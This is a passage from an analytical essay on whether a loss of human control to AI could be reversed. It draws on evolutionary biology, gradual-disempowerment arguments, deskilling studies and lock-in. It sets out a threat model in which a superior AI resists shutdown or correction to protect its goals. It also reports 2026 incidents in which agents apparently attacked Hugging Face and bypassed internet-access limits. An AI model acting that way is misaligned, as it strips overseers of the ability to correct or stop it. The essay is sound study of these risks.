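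A transfer of control can also be irreversible for one actor and reversible for another. A successor AI might be able to return control to people who could not force it to do so. The same applies among humans, since the world's governments might together be able to shut down a system that no single minister could. A transfer might also be reversible in one respect but not in another. For example, a parliament might recover its legal right to reject AI-drafted laws when its members could no longer tell what those laws would do.

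Whether the loss of a skill is irreversible depends largely on how soon people need the skill. A country whose surgeons had all retired could train new ones from textbooks and videos, perhaps in fifteen years, but the loss would be irreversible for a patient whose appendix burst before then.

*From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) classifies an AI system as merely an instrument if people could remove its output without reorganizing their usual ways of thinking. Shi puts current tools in this category, but says that AI also commonly organizes or retrieves information for people, and that steady two-way routines between people and AI are emerging. Someone who has developed such routines can still go back, but it will take relearning.

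People might also lose the wish to return. The grandchildren of emigrants are often free to move to the village their family left but never think of doing so. They may have good reasons to prefer where they live, so this isn't necessarily a loss. It would be more troubling if an AI system shaped people's preferences to make them content with its rule.

Strictly speaking, people who could go back but don't want to are in a reversible situation. But without the wish to return, they won't recover any of the other three things either. A population with the skills and legal power to dismiss its AI government will keep that government forever if nobody ever wants to dismiss it, and those people would have no reason to try to revive the wish.

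### Inevitability, permanence, path dependence and lock-in

A change is inevitable if people cannot prevent it, and irreversible if they cannot undo it afterwards. Smashing a vase is irreversible even though people can avoid doing it. A change can also be inevitable without being irreversible, like nightfall, which ends by morning.

Permanence concerns how long a state lasts. Humans might be unable to remove a successor that later broke down by itself, perhaps because it ran out of a resource it needed. Its rule would have been irreversible for humans but not permanent. The contented population's arrangement would be permanent, even though the population could have reversed it at any time. So even if an arrangement lasts a thousand years, someone might have been able to end it.

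A process is path dependent if earlier choices affect which later ones are available or attractive. Sunstein discusses a court opinion in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, argued that officials are less likely to abandon a project that is nearly complete than one that has just begun. Breyer attributed this partly to a deep-seated reluctance to tear down what people have built. Officials who feel that reluctance could still cancel the project. Path dependence therefore makes reversal less likely or harder, and makes it impossible only in extreme cases.

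Lock-in holds particular values or institutions in place for a very long time. People sometimes want a mild version of it. Sunstein's example is a constitution, which a society adopts to limit what it can do later. An irreversible change doesn't have to lock in values or institutions. If humans died out and their successors kept revising their own values every century, the extinction would be irreversible for humans even though no values had been fixed.

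### Humans rebuilt from records

Suppose that humans die out under a successor AI that keeps their genomes, books, films and medical records on file. A thousand years later, it synthesizes the DNA, grows children in artificial wombs and raises them in a replica of a twenty-first-century town. They learn English from recordings and eventually have children of their own. Has the AI reversed human extinction?

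If a posthuman successor re-created humans after they had died out, it would reverse the transition in some respects. There would be living people again, with human bodies and much the same range of talents, and their lives would matter as much as anyone's. If all that mattered was that the universe contain humans, the successor would have restored what was lost.

However, the people who died would still be gone, and so would the chain of parents teaching children, through which people pass on a good deal that nobody writes down. The children's first teachers would be machines working from archives, so the children might speak perfect English but get humor slightly wrong. Later generations would have a real human culture, but one that began in the replica town.

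Sunstein's idea of uniqueness explains why this might matter. He describes the view that people value a wild river partly for its origin and history, so an artificial one would not be an adequate substitute, however closely it resembled the original. The comparison is imperfect because a fake river is inferior to a real one, whereas the rebuilt humans would be full persons. Someone can welcome their existence and still deny that it makes up for the deaths of everyone before them, much as the birth of a second child doesn't undo the death of the first.

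Roden's 2013 definition has another odd result in this case. It counts every wide descendant of a posthuman as posthuman, so if the successor was posthuman, the rebuilt humans would be too, even though no doctor could tell them apart from people alive today.

It also matters that only the successor could do the rebuilding. After the Second World War, Poles chose to rebuild the old town of Warsaw, partly from eighteenth-century paintings, and many of them had known the original, so they could judge the result. In the thought experiment, humans don't make that choice, and the rebuilt humans would know the old world only through the successor's archive. Sunstein (2018) notes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that outsiders may never know whether an attempt at restoration is enough. The rebuilt humans would have the same problem in judging the restoration of their own past.

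The recreated humans would also depend on the successor's goodwill, at least at first. The successor would have restored human existence but not human control, and it could presumably end the project as easily as it had started it. If it handed over the planet and left, humans would have control again, but they would not be the same humans who had lost it.

So a bank of stored genomes gives people before the transition very little power to reverse it. The bank helps only if the successor wants to use it, so relying on it means predicting the successor's values. Humans could instead build an automatic ark, set to grow new people after a thousand years. They would then have arranged the reversal themselves, but they would still be relying on the successor to leave the ark alone for all that time.

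### One-way changes in evolution

Biologists have studied irreversible change for more than a century and can test some of their ideas in the laboratory. The closest thing in biology to a succession is a major transition, in which organisms that once lived separately become parts of a larger one. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the idea in 1995. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, one feature of such a transition was that things that had been able to reproduce by themselves could now do so only within the larger unit. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's original list of transitions included the change from primate societies to human societies with language, but critics objected that this change doesn't fit because humans did not merge into a larger individual.

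Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also coined the phrase "contingent irreversibility". Times Higher Education's *Selfish rebels in a parliament of genes*, a review of their book, explains that something may lose the ability to reproduce alone after reproducing for long enough as part of a larger whole. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, are the standard example. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria. Inside another cell, those bacteria no longer needed the genes for independent life, so damage to these genes did them no harm, and mitochondria have since lost most of their genes. The irreversibility is called contingent because the loss need not be related to why the partnership was originally useful.

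*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* explains the biologist Boomsma's view that a major transition originates when formerly independent units become irreversibly committed to the whole. This makes all major transitions irreversible by definition, so anyone who argued that the rise of AI is irreversible because it is a major transition would first have to show that it was irreversible.

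*Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that simpler organisms go on living alongside more complex ones after a major transition. Mitochondria can't leave their host cells, but bacteria that never joined a larger cell still thrive almost everywhere. If succession followed this pattern, it would be irreversible for people who had come to depend on AI. A community that had kept its own farms, schools and hospitals running without AI might carry on, though it would have to live beside a much more powerful neighbour.

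The Belgian palaeontologist Louis Dollo made a broader claim, that evolution doesn't return to earlier forms. *Multidomain ribosomal protein trees and the planctobacterial origin of neomura (eukaryotes, archaebacteria)* gives one reason to believe him. A change to a single letter of DNA can easily revert, but turning a complex cell back into a bacterium would mean undoing a huge number of duplications, deletions and changes of function. The paper compares this to the rubble of a bombed city reassembling itself by chance, which no law of physics forbids but which never happens.

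People rebuild bombed cities because they have plans and bring in bricks from elsewhere. Dollo's law concerns reversal without a plan, so it gives little guidance about a government that has kept the manuals and is trying to regain control of its ministries.

Biologists also dispute how strictly the law holds. The best-known argument is about stick insects, many of which have no wings. Some researchers infer from the family tree that several winged species descend from wingless ancestors and so regained wings that had been lost. Critics reply that the same tree is also consistent with many lineages losing their wings separately and none regaining them. The answer depends heavily on how much easier one assumes it is to lose wings than to regain them. Even if wings did return, they may not have evolved from scratch. The insects may have kept most of the genes for building wings because those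 genes had other uses.

### Sending yeast back to single cells

Yeast allows a more direct test because its simplest multicellular form evolves quickly. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* reports that clusters known as snowflake yeast can evolve from single cells in as little as seven days. A single mutation that keeps daughter cells attached to their mothers is enough to produce them.

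Kuzdzal‐Fick, Chen and Balázsi (2019), in *Disadvantages and benefits of evolved unicellularity versus multicellularity in budding yeast*, tested the reverse change, from clumps to single cells. They began three lines from a strain that naturally grows in clumps. Each day they shook the cultures, let them stand for 45 minutes so the larger clumps sank, and started the next culture with 20 microlitres from the top, where single cells and small clumps remained. In parallel control lines, they mixed the culture just before taking the sample, so that sinking made no difference. After 28 daily rounds, the three lines sampled from the top had evolved single-celled yeast.

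The researchers sequenced a sample from each of the three yeast lines and found a total of four different mutations in *AMN1*, a gene that affects whether daughter cells separate. One of the mutations cut the protein short near its beginning. So the yeast returned to single-celled life in four weeks, but not necessarily to the DNA of any earlier single-celled ancestor.

When the yeast went back to living as single cells, it also coped less well with freezing and thawing, hydrogen peroxide and alcohol than the clumps had, though it grew faster when it wasn't under stress. Whether it was better off as single cells therefore depended on its environment.

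This is good evidence that a transition can be easy to reverse while it is still simple, but much weaker evidence about later stages. The cells in a clump hadn't specialized, so each could still live alone, which mitochondria can no longer do.

Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, used mathematical models to study how returning to single-celled life might go from easy to hard. They imagined an environment that sometimes favours grouped cells and sometimes single ones. Cells of the favoured type start with a fitness (roughly, a rate of reproduction) of 1, and cells of the other type start with 1 − *c*, where *c* is the disadvantage of being the wrong type. Grouped cells then pick up mutations with a total benefit of *S*, a fifth of which they keep when the environment favours single cells.

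In the model's first kind of ratchet, whatever makes a cell better at living in a group makes it equally worse at living alone. Suppose the environment now changes to favour single cells. A cell that leaves the group has a fitness of 1 − *S*, and one that stays has a fitness of 1 − *c* + *S*/5. If the effects of the mutations simply add up, the advantage of leaving is

$$(1-S)-\left(1-c+\tfrac{1}{5}S\right)=c-\tfrac{6}{5}S$$

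With *c* at 0.1, this advantage is gone once *S* reaches about 0.083, which takes roughly three mutations of average size in the model. Without the ratchet, a cell that left would keep its fitness of 1, so the advantage would be *c* − *S*/5, and removing it would take seventeen or eighteen average mutations.

The simulation results are consistent with this arithmetic. Libby and colleagues let populations evolve for various lengths of time in an environment that favoured groups, then switched to one that favoured single cells and counted how long single cells took to make up 99% of the population. With the ratchet, populations that had evolved longer in the first environment took longer to return to single cells. In the extreme case, where single cells had become less fit than grouped ones in both environments, some populations still contained grouped cells when the simulation ended after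 300 rounds. But when they raised *c* to 0.5, the ratchet made no visible difference in the time they examined, probably because, by the formula, removing so large an advantage would take about fifteen average mutations.

A second kind of ratchet makes it rarer for cells to leave the group, for instance by deleting a gene that single cells need. While the environment favours groups, a lineage that keeps producing single cells wastes some of its offspring, so natural selection reduces how often it produces them. In the models, each kind of ratchet also creates conditions that favour the other.

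Something similar could happen in a hospital. Once its wards and work schedules have been redesigned around AI diagnosis, diagnosis by doctors alone will work worse there than it used to, even if the doctors are as good as ever, which resembles the first ratchet. If medical schools then stop teaching unaided diagnosis because nobody uses it, that resembles the second. The yeast model explains how a change that is easy to reverse in its first year could be very hard to reverse in its twentieth without anyone having decided that it should be, though it is not evidence that hospitals behave this way.

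### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) thinks that humans and AI might themselves go through a major transition. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, he imagines a society that requires everyone to carry an AI device and gives each child a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Human-machine pairs would then differ from one another, reproduce and resemble their parents. If some pairs left more descendants than others, natural selection could act on the pair as a unit. Rainey expects that each partner would come to depend more on the other, until the law was no longer needed to keep them together.

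He illustrates the early stage with an experiment on bacteria that glow red or green. The experimenters placed mixtures in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to an even mix and used each to start two new wells. After 35 rounds the communities were still mixed. When the experimenters chose the wells at random instead, the green bacteria, which grow faster, took over completely.

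The mixture lasted because the experimenters kept enforcing it, and they could have ended it by stopping. Rainey predicts that with continued selection the two kinds would evolve interactions that kept the mixture stable without enforcement. Similarly, in his imagined society, people could repeal the law as long as the pairing depended on it. The change would become hard to reverse only once they could no longer manage without their devices.

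Rainey developed the idea with the biologist Michael Hochberg in a 2025 paper. Its opening, reproduced in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describes an AI "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function" that becomes part of the infrastructure of society. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), humans might one day provide the reproduction and energy for a combined system while AI served as its information centre. The summary lists signs that this has begun, including AI's influence on people's choice of partner and the growing difficulty of managing without it.

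The comparison fails first on reproduction, because neither a single AI that everyone uses nor the combination of that AI and its users has offspring. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) accepts that such a system remains largely outside "full Darwinian individuality", though it could change which humans do well and so push towards a transition. He places today's large language models in this category. A new individual would require AI systems that reproduce and evolve alongside humans, or ones that parents reliably pass on to their children.

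Businesses might reach that point sooner than families. Rainey suggests that a company could store its routines and its methods of training and decision-making in an AI system, then copy the system to a new site and recruit new staff around it. The copy would be something like the company's offspring, and market competition would favour companies that copied themselves well. These companies would tend to keep employees who did what the system required. This is speculative too, but it would not require a law about children or a change in human biology.

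Dependence on AI also differs from mitochondria's dependence on their host cells, because a person who can't find the way home without a phone can still have children. Shi similarly argues that a navigation system can become indispensable while remaining an aid external to the mind. He finds no evidence yet that people and AI share the kind of lasting, jointly revised picture of events that would make them one thinking individual.

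Hochberg told the institute that such a transformation would be neither anomalous "nor necessarily threatening", because in many of life's great transitions the parts lost some autonomy but formed more complex and stable wholes. That offers little reassurance about the place humans would have in the whole. Rainey's 2026 paper points out that when two microbes merged into the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion, and that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's role even though they had made the AI.

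The timing doesn't match either. Natural selection takes many generations to change humans, but people can lose a skill in one generation by not teaching it. Humans could therefore become dependent on AI long before they merged with it biologically. But unlike the ancestors of mitochondria, they could also see the loss coming and keep teaching the skills they no longer relied on, just as a navy that relies on satellites can still teach its officers to navigate by the stars.

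## Whether humans could take control back

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. For example, a parliament has some control over housing if rents fall when it passes laws to lower them. If rents stop responding to such laws, it has lost that control, even if no one else has gained it. They point out that humans could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI taking charge. There would then be no AI to remove from power, and taking control back would mean making laws, budgets and votes work again.

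Humans could also lose control of details and still control policy. For example, a minister who doesn't understand the payroll software may still decide what teachers earn.

Writers who think humans would not regain control after losing it rely mainly on three arguments: anyone who tried would lose out to competitors, people would depend on AI too heavily to manage without it, and a sufficiently powerful AI would stop any attempt. The first two could hold even if every AI system did exactly what its owners asked, but the third requires a system with reasons to resist.

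### Competition

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose their influence through many separate decisions to delegate work to AI, with no takeover and no sudden leap in what AI can do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, partly because people steer them on purpose (by voting, for example) and partly because none of them can run without people.
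2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role.
3. Companies and governments that keep people in those roles anyway will lose ground to rivals that don't.
4. Once these systems no longer need people, they will drift away from what people want, and people will have less power to pull them back.
5. Trouble in one system will spread to the others, because money buys political influence and political power shapes both markets and culture.
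6. People will therefore end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and unable to recover that ability.

The claim about need is easiest to see in the economy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Shops stock what ordinary people want because those people have money, and most of them have it because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI unless a government redistributed it. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues consider, people grow richer while the share of the economy that responds to what they want shrinks towards zero. In the harsher one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

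Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the spread of schooling and political rights to this need, since a state that wants skilled workers and willing recruits has to offer them something. They compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies with present-day states funded by oil, which can be less responsive to their citizens. Rulers also have to consider that soldiers might refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and would have less reason to worry about this if their soldiers were automated.

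The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always depended on human minds, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most content, a harmful idea could keep spreading after it had ruined the people who believed it.

The drift would be hard to reverse because it would weaken people's tools for reversing it. A strike works when the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works when customers have money to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would not solve the problem, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

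Competition would also deter anyone from taking control back alone. A company that took decisions back from AI would become slower and more expensive than its rivals, and a country that did so might fall behind militarily. But if all the major powers took back the same decisions at once, none would fall behind the others, so they might together be able to reverse a loss of control that no country could reverse alone. Such agreements are hard to reach, though governments did agree to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

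A state might also keep serving people after it stops needing them. Rich democracies spend enormous sums on pensioners, most of whom neither work nor fight, and Norway has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues since the 1970s. Established rights can evidently outlast some of the need that helped create them. But neither example is a severe test of what would happen in a state that needed nobody's work, which would be new. Today's workers expect to become pensioners, and Norway still taxes its citizens and relies on their labour.

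Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback loops in the scenario make matters worse, and that society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. His counterexamples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America, which demanded rules on AI in 2023. The skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than textile workers were. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so the transition could take different courses or reverse.

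Jedlička is right that conflict is likely, and it might well stop the process early. But resistance depends on leverage that the process removes. Screenwriters could bargain in 2023 because studios still needed them to write scripts. The Luddites were less successful, and Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, and they suggest measures such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue. They disagree with Jedlička mainly about how long resistance would stay effective, and there is little evidence about that.

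Differences between countries could also help because a country that had kept its human judges and engineers could later train new ones for countries that hadn't. Jedlička doesn't discuss this.

People might also keep ownership and legal authority throughout, but this might not be enough to let them change course, even if humans hold all the shares in AI companies and parliament can still repeal any law. Kulveit and colleagues cite Ben Millidge's argument that ownership isn't enough in a period of rapid growth, because England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is evidence that owners can lose relative influence. It is weaker evidence that humans as a whole could lose control irreversibly, since the people who displaced the landowners were also human.

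Legal authority depends on enforcement. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on whether AI could be a person in law, points out that licences, liability and sanctions all presume a state that can compel obedience. The competition argument is compatible with such enforcement, because it doesn't require AI systems to disobey anyone. If a court ordered a company to dismiss its AI manager, the company could do so. Ownership is therefore a stronger objection to the competition argument than to an argument in which the AI resists.

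*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise holds that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide and some means of replacing the systems they use. But it adds that people can keep the legal authority to stop a system after stopping it has become impractical.

### Dependence

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, call the extreme case "irreversible entanglement" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In their account, AI first handles emails and administrative tasks, and later manages whole supply chains. Business then moves at a pace that only more AI can match, so each delegation creates a need for the next. Eventually essential services can't run without AI, and people have lost the skills to take over again. They compare AI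 at that stage with the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption.

The comparison with electricity shows why dependence on AI is serious, but it also gives some reason to think people could end it. If a country suddenly cut off its electricity, hospital patients would soon die. Yet Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, after relying on coal for more than a century, without losing power, because it had built replacements first. People who depended on AI could similarly withdraw it from one office at a time, or replace a system they distrusted with another. This gradual approach would fail if they had to act fast, or if every available system had the same fault. It would also require people who could do the work.

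Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes that the loss of such people has a "reversibility threshold". Beyond it, institutions can't rebuild human expertise by normal means, because the investment would have to be large and sustained and would compete with simply using more AI. Sahoo models the capacity of people in an institution to challenge and change what AI recommends. If *C* is that capacity, then from one year to the next

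$$C_{t+1}=C_t\,(1-\delta D_t-\alpha U_t)$$

Here *D* is the share of decisions that the institution delegates to AI, and *U* is 1 if people leave their capacity unused and 0 if they use it. Sahoo sets δ, the yearly loss from delegation, at 0.08 and α, the yearly loss from disuse, at 0.09. With full delegation and no practice, capacity falls by 17% a year, so about 6% of it remains after 15 years. Sahoo reports that institutions reach the threshold in 15 to 20 years with these values, in 8 to 12 years if skills decay faster, and in 40 to 50 years if they decay more slowly.

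Sahoo's equation has no term for learning, so capacity can never rise, and any steady loss will eventually carry it below any chosen level. Sahoo takes the threshold that appears in every case as a sign of robustness, but it follows from this assumption. The evidence for the figures is also poor. Sahoo cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* for the finding that complex cognitive skills decay by 10–20% a month. Sahoo also says that US federal spending on prevention in 2024 was $92 billion, or about 52% of all federal spending, but the government spent more than $6 trillion that year. The dates deserve no weight, but the idea of a threshold is worth keeping, since expertise could become too expensive for any ordinary budget to restore.

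*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a model that includes relearning. In it, people's ability grows with practice and decays when an outside provider does the work, and recovery time depends on how much capacity to relearn they have left. Recovery takes 28 units of time when that capacity is 0.25 on the model's scale, a figure meant for individuals, and 77.8 when it is 0.01, a figure meant for whole institutions. These units aren't years, but in the model a nearly complete loss takes about 2.8 times as long to repair as a partial one.

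The paper calls dependency practically irreversible when people's capacity to relearn is low. But people do recover even then, so whether it counts as irreversible depends on how much time is allowed for recovery. The paper recommends keeping that capacity above roughly 0.10 through training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships.

It also compares the loss of skills to the loss of genes in bacteria that live inside other cells, and calls both irreversible. That seems too strong for skills, because a society can keep written instructions for a skill nobody practises, or send people abroad to learn from those who still have it.

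### What happens to skills that people stop using

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 paper in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. It studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The paper compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

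If AI caused the drop, it cut experienced doctors' detection rate by about a fifth within three months. The study can't establish the cause, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The clinics also became busier, going from about 800 colonoscopies in the first period to about 1,400 in the second, including those done with AI, so haste or fatigue may explain part of the drop. For judging irreversibility, the most important gap is that the study didn't test whether the doctors recovered after a period of working without AI. The lost skill might come back within weeks.

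Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If other professions followed this pattern, people who had supervised AI for years might manage the routine parts of their old jobs but struggle with the parts that require judgement.

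Some people will never learn the skill at all. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without one, but 17% worse in an exam everyone took unaided. A version designed to give hints improved practice results by 127% and largely removed the harm, so the effect on learning depends heavily on how people design and use the tool. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop training for a job before AI can do it, because they expect it soon will.

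All three studies took place where teachers, manuals and skilled colleagues were still available, so they offer little guidance on how a ministry would manage twenty years after its last human tax inspector retired. They support the more modest claim that some skills weaken when people rely on automation and that beginners may fail to acquire them. They do not refute the reply that people can relearn lost skills. A cooperative AI could even teach people those skills and keep the service running while they learned.

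But people can relearn only what people once knew. If AI systems redesigned the power grid in ways that no engineer had ever understood, people would have to work out the new grid from scratch or build a simpler one beside it. That could take decades even with the AI's help, and longer without it.

### Superior power

An uncooperative AI might not let people try. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which activating a superintelligence before anyone has solved the problem of giving it the right goals is an irreversible act. It quotes Nick Bostrom's view that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. The reasoning goes like this:

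1. Someone builds an AI that is far better than people at planning, technology and persuasion.
2. Some of its goals conflict with human ones.
3. It would achieve those goals less well if people switched it off or altered it, so it has a reason to prevent both.
4. It has the means to prevent them, or can get them.
5. So people can't regain control once it starts to act on that reason.

The third step doesn't require the AI to fear death or enjoy power. A system whose only goal is to make as much steel as possible will make less if someone turns it off.

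Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this argument. They say that people may have only one chance to get such a system right, and may find it as hard to contain as a group of three-year-olds would find an adult. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argued earlier, and more generally, that as AI becomes more capable it becomes more autonomous, and human control over it declines.

The conclusion would be hard to reject if an AI were far more capable than humans and its goals really conflicted with theirs, but both conditions are open to doubt. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that resources and continued operation could help an AI achieve other goals, but deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power or resist intervention. An AI might have goals with a limited scope, or might treat obeying a shutdown order as part of doing its job properly. But developers would need to know that it had such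 goals before it became powerful enough to prevent a shutdown.

The comparison with small children also makes it look easier than it is for an AI to turn its intelligence into the means to resist control. Adults don't depend on three-year-olds, whereas AI is designed by people and runs in data centres that people own, power and repair. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this dependence when they propose that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They think such sabotage would be relatively easy, with options that extend to physical attacks on data centres. The proposal is consistent with their warning, because states would act before anyone had lost control. But it implies that an AI's power to resist depends on where it runs and who maintains it, as well as on how intelligent it is.

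Roden's test of whether machines could function outside the human system therefore helps show whether humans could take control back. An AI that still needed human technicians would have to persuade, pay or threaten them, and they might refuse. A self-sufficient AI could ignore their refusal. But an AI might not need to be self-sufficient to stay in control. If millions of people relied on a system and liked it, many of them would defend it without being asked.

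Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, argue that people could keep control without proving that an AI always behaves well. They would deny AI systems three powers:

- to make decisions that are very costly to reverse, such as using military force;
- to control critical resources directly, such as weapons or large computing clusters;
- to expand their own permissions or capacity without outside approval.

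Shu and Wei present a theorem that, under these limits, the highest authority stays with a human institution. The proof assumes that the limits hold, but the argument from superior power concerns an AI that might be able to overcome them. The limits also don't cover the many small, reversible decisions through which people could become dependent. Handing over the payroll, for example, wouldn't be listed as an irreversible act. Shu and Wei expect organisations to gradually weaken the limits to cut costs and delays. Even so, the limits would give people more time, because an AI that starts with few powers has to gain more before it can prevent its own removal.

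A superior AI might also give control back. If it wanted people to govern themselves, and they asked to, it could step aside.

An AI that shared human aims in a general way might still refuse to give control back. One that wanted people to be healthy, for example, might keep running the hospitals because it correctly judged that people would run them worse. The AI would also have to value human control for its own sake, or at least treat the decision as one for humans to make.

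The AI would also need to know whom to obey. According to *On Controllability of AI*, if malicious people can't control an AI, everyone else has lost control of it too, and if they can, the AI is unsafe. But an AI could in principle follow a rule for deciding whom to obey, much as civil servants do. They hand over power to whoever wins an election and may refuse a general who arrives with tanks, and they can follow this procedure without judging which of the two would govern better. People would have to write the AI's rule before they lost control, and the AI would have to follow it for as long as it ruled (whether its values would last that long is a separate question). People would also need to have kept enough skill to use the power it handed back.

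### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 two leading developers halted some of their own systems, which tests a small part of these arguments. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a swarm of its AI agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and moved to contain the agents. OpenAI then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

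OpenAI stopped another training run after an agent got past the limits on its internet access on 20 September. The company then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any evaluation or use of them that involved tools (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

So in 2026 developers could still stop their own systems, even ones that had broken out of their restrictions, and were willing to do so at some disadvantage to themselves. This counts against the view that competition already makes a pause impossible. It also shows that an AI can be capable of attacking another company but unable to prevent its own developer from shutting it down.

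The pauses are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because these systems weren't far more capable than the people in charge of them. Even with these systems, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents, and nobody can stop a system for misbehaving until they know it has. The summer pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run, and a company under competitive pressure would probably do much the same.

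The companies mainly stopped training and testing, which hardly any hospital or tax office depends on. Withdrawing models already in use would be harder, and a developer can't recall a model at all once it has let the public download the files. Running a tax office without AI for a month, after it had relied on AI for five years, would be a closer test of whether people could take control back.

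## Whether a successor's values could become permanent

Even if humans could never take back control, their successor's values might keep changing. Rome ruled Egypt for most of seven centuries, and Egyptians had little prospect of ending that rule. Egyptian Christians could not remove the emperor during the persecution of 303, but ten years later Christianity was legal, and before the end of the century the emperors had made it the state religion.

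Lock-in could also happen without humans losing control, since a human government could stay in full command of its AI systems and use them to preserve its own values forever. An argument for lock-in therefore has to be separate from an argument that humans would lose control.

The best-known argument is by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that humans can, would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values perfectly. They argue that it would also make it feasible to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This is a claim about what someone could do, so it may be true even if nobody tries.

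Many rulers have wanted to make their values permanent, and none has managed it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill attributes this to the limits of their technology. Rulers die, they can't settle what the next generation will value, and the institutions they leave behind follow their wishes only loosely. An AI need not age, and its designers may be able to choose its values. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

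The argument for lock-in has some premises about technology:

- Designers can give an AGI a goal and know that it has that goal.
- They can store the goal, or the whole AGI, as digital data, which computers can copy exactly.
- Error correction can repair damaged copies, and machines can replace worn-out hardware without altering the data.
- The AGI can keep its goal while it learns.

It also has premises about politics:

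- Someone who wants to fix certain values (possibly the AI itself) gains enough power to do so.
- No rival can overthrow or outgrow whoever that is.

### Five copies of a goal

The premises about copying and repair are the most secure. Suppose a government keeps its AGI's goal as a file in each of five vaults. Each file has a 0.001 chance of corruption in any one year, independently of the others. At the end of the year a machine compares the five files and overwrites any that disagree with the majority. The scheme can fail only if at least three files go bad in the same year. There are ten ways to choose three files out of five, and the cases of four or five bad files add almost nothing, so the chance is

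$$\binom{5}{3}(0.001)^3(0.999)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.001)^4(0.999)+(0.001)^5\approx 10^{-8}$$

That is about one failure in 100 million years, whereas a single file would last about a thousand years on average.

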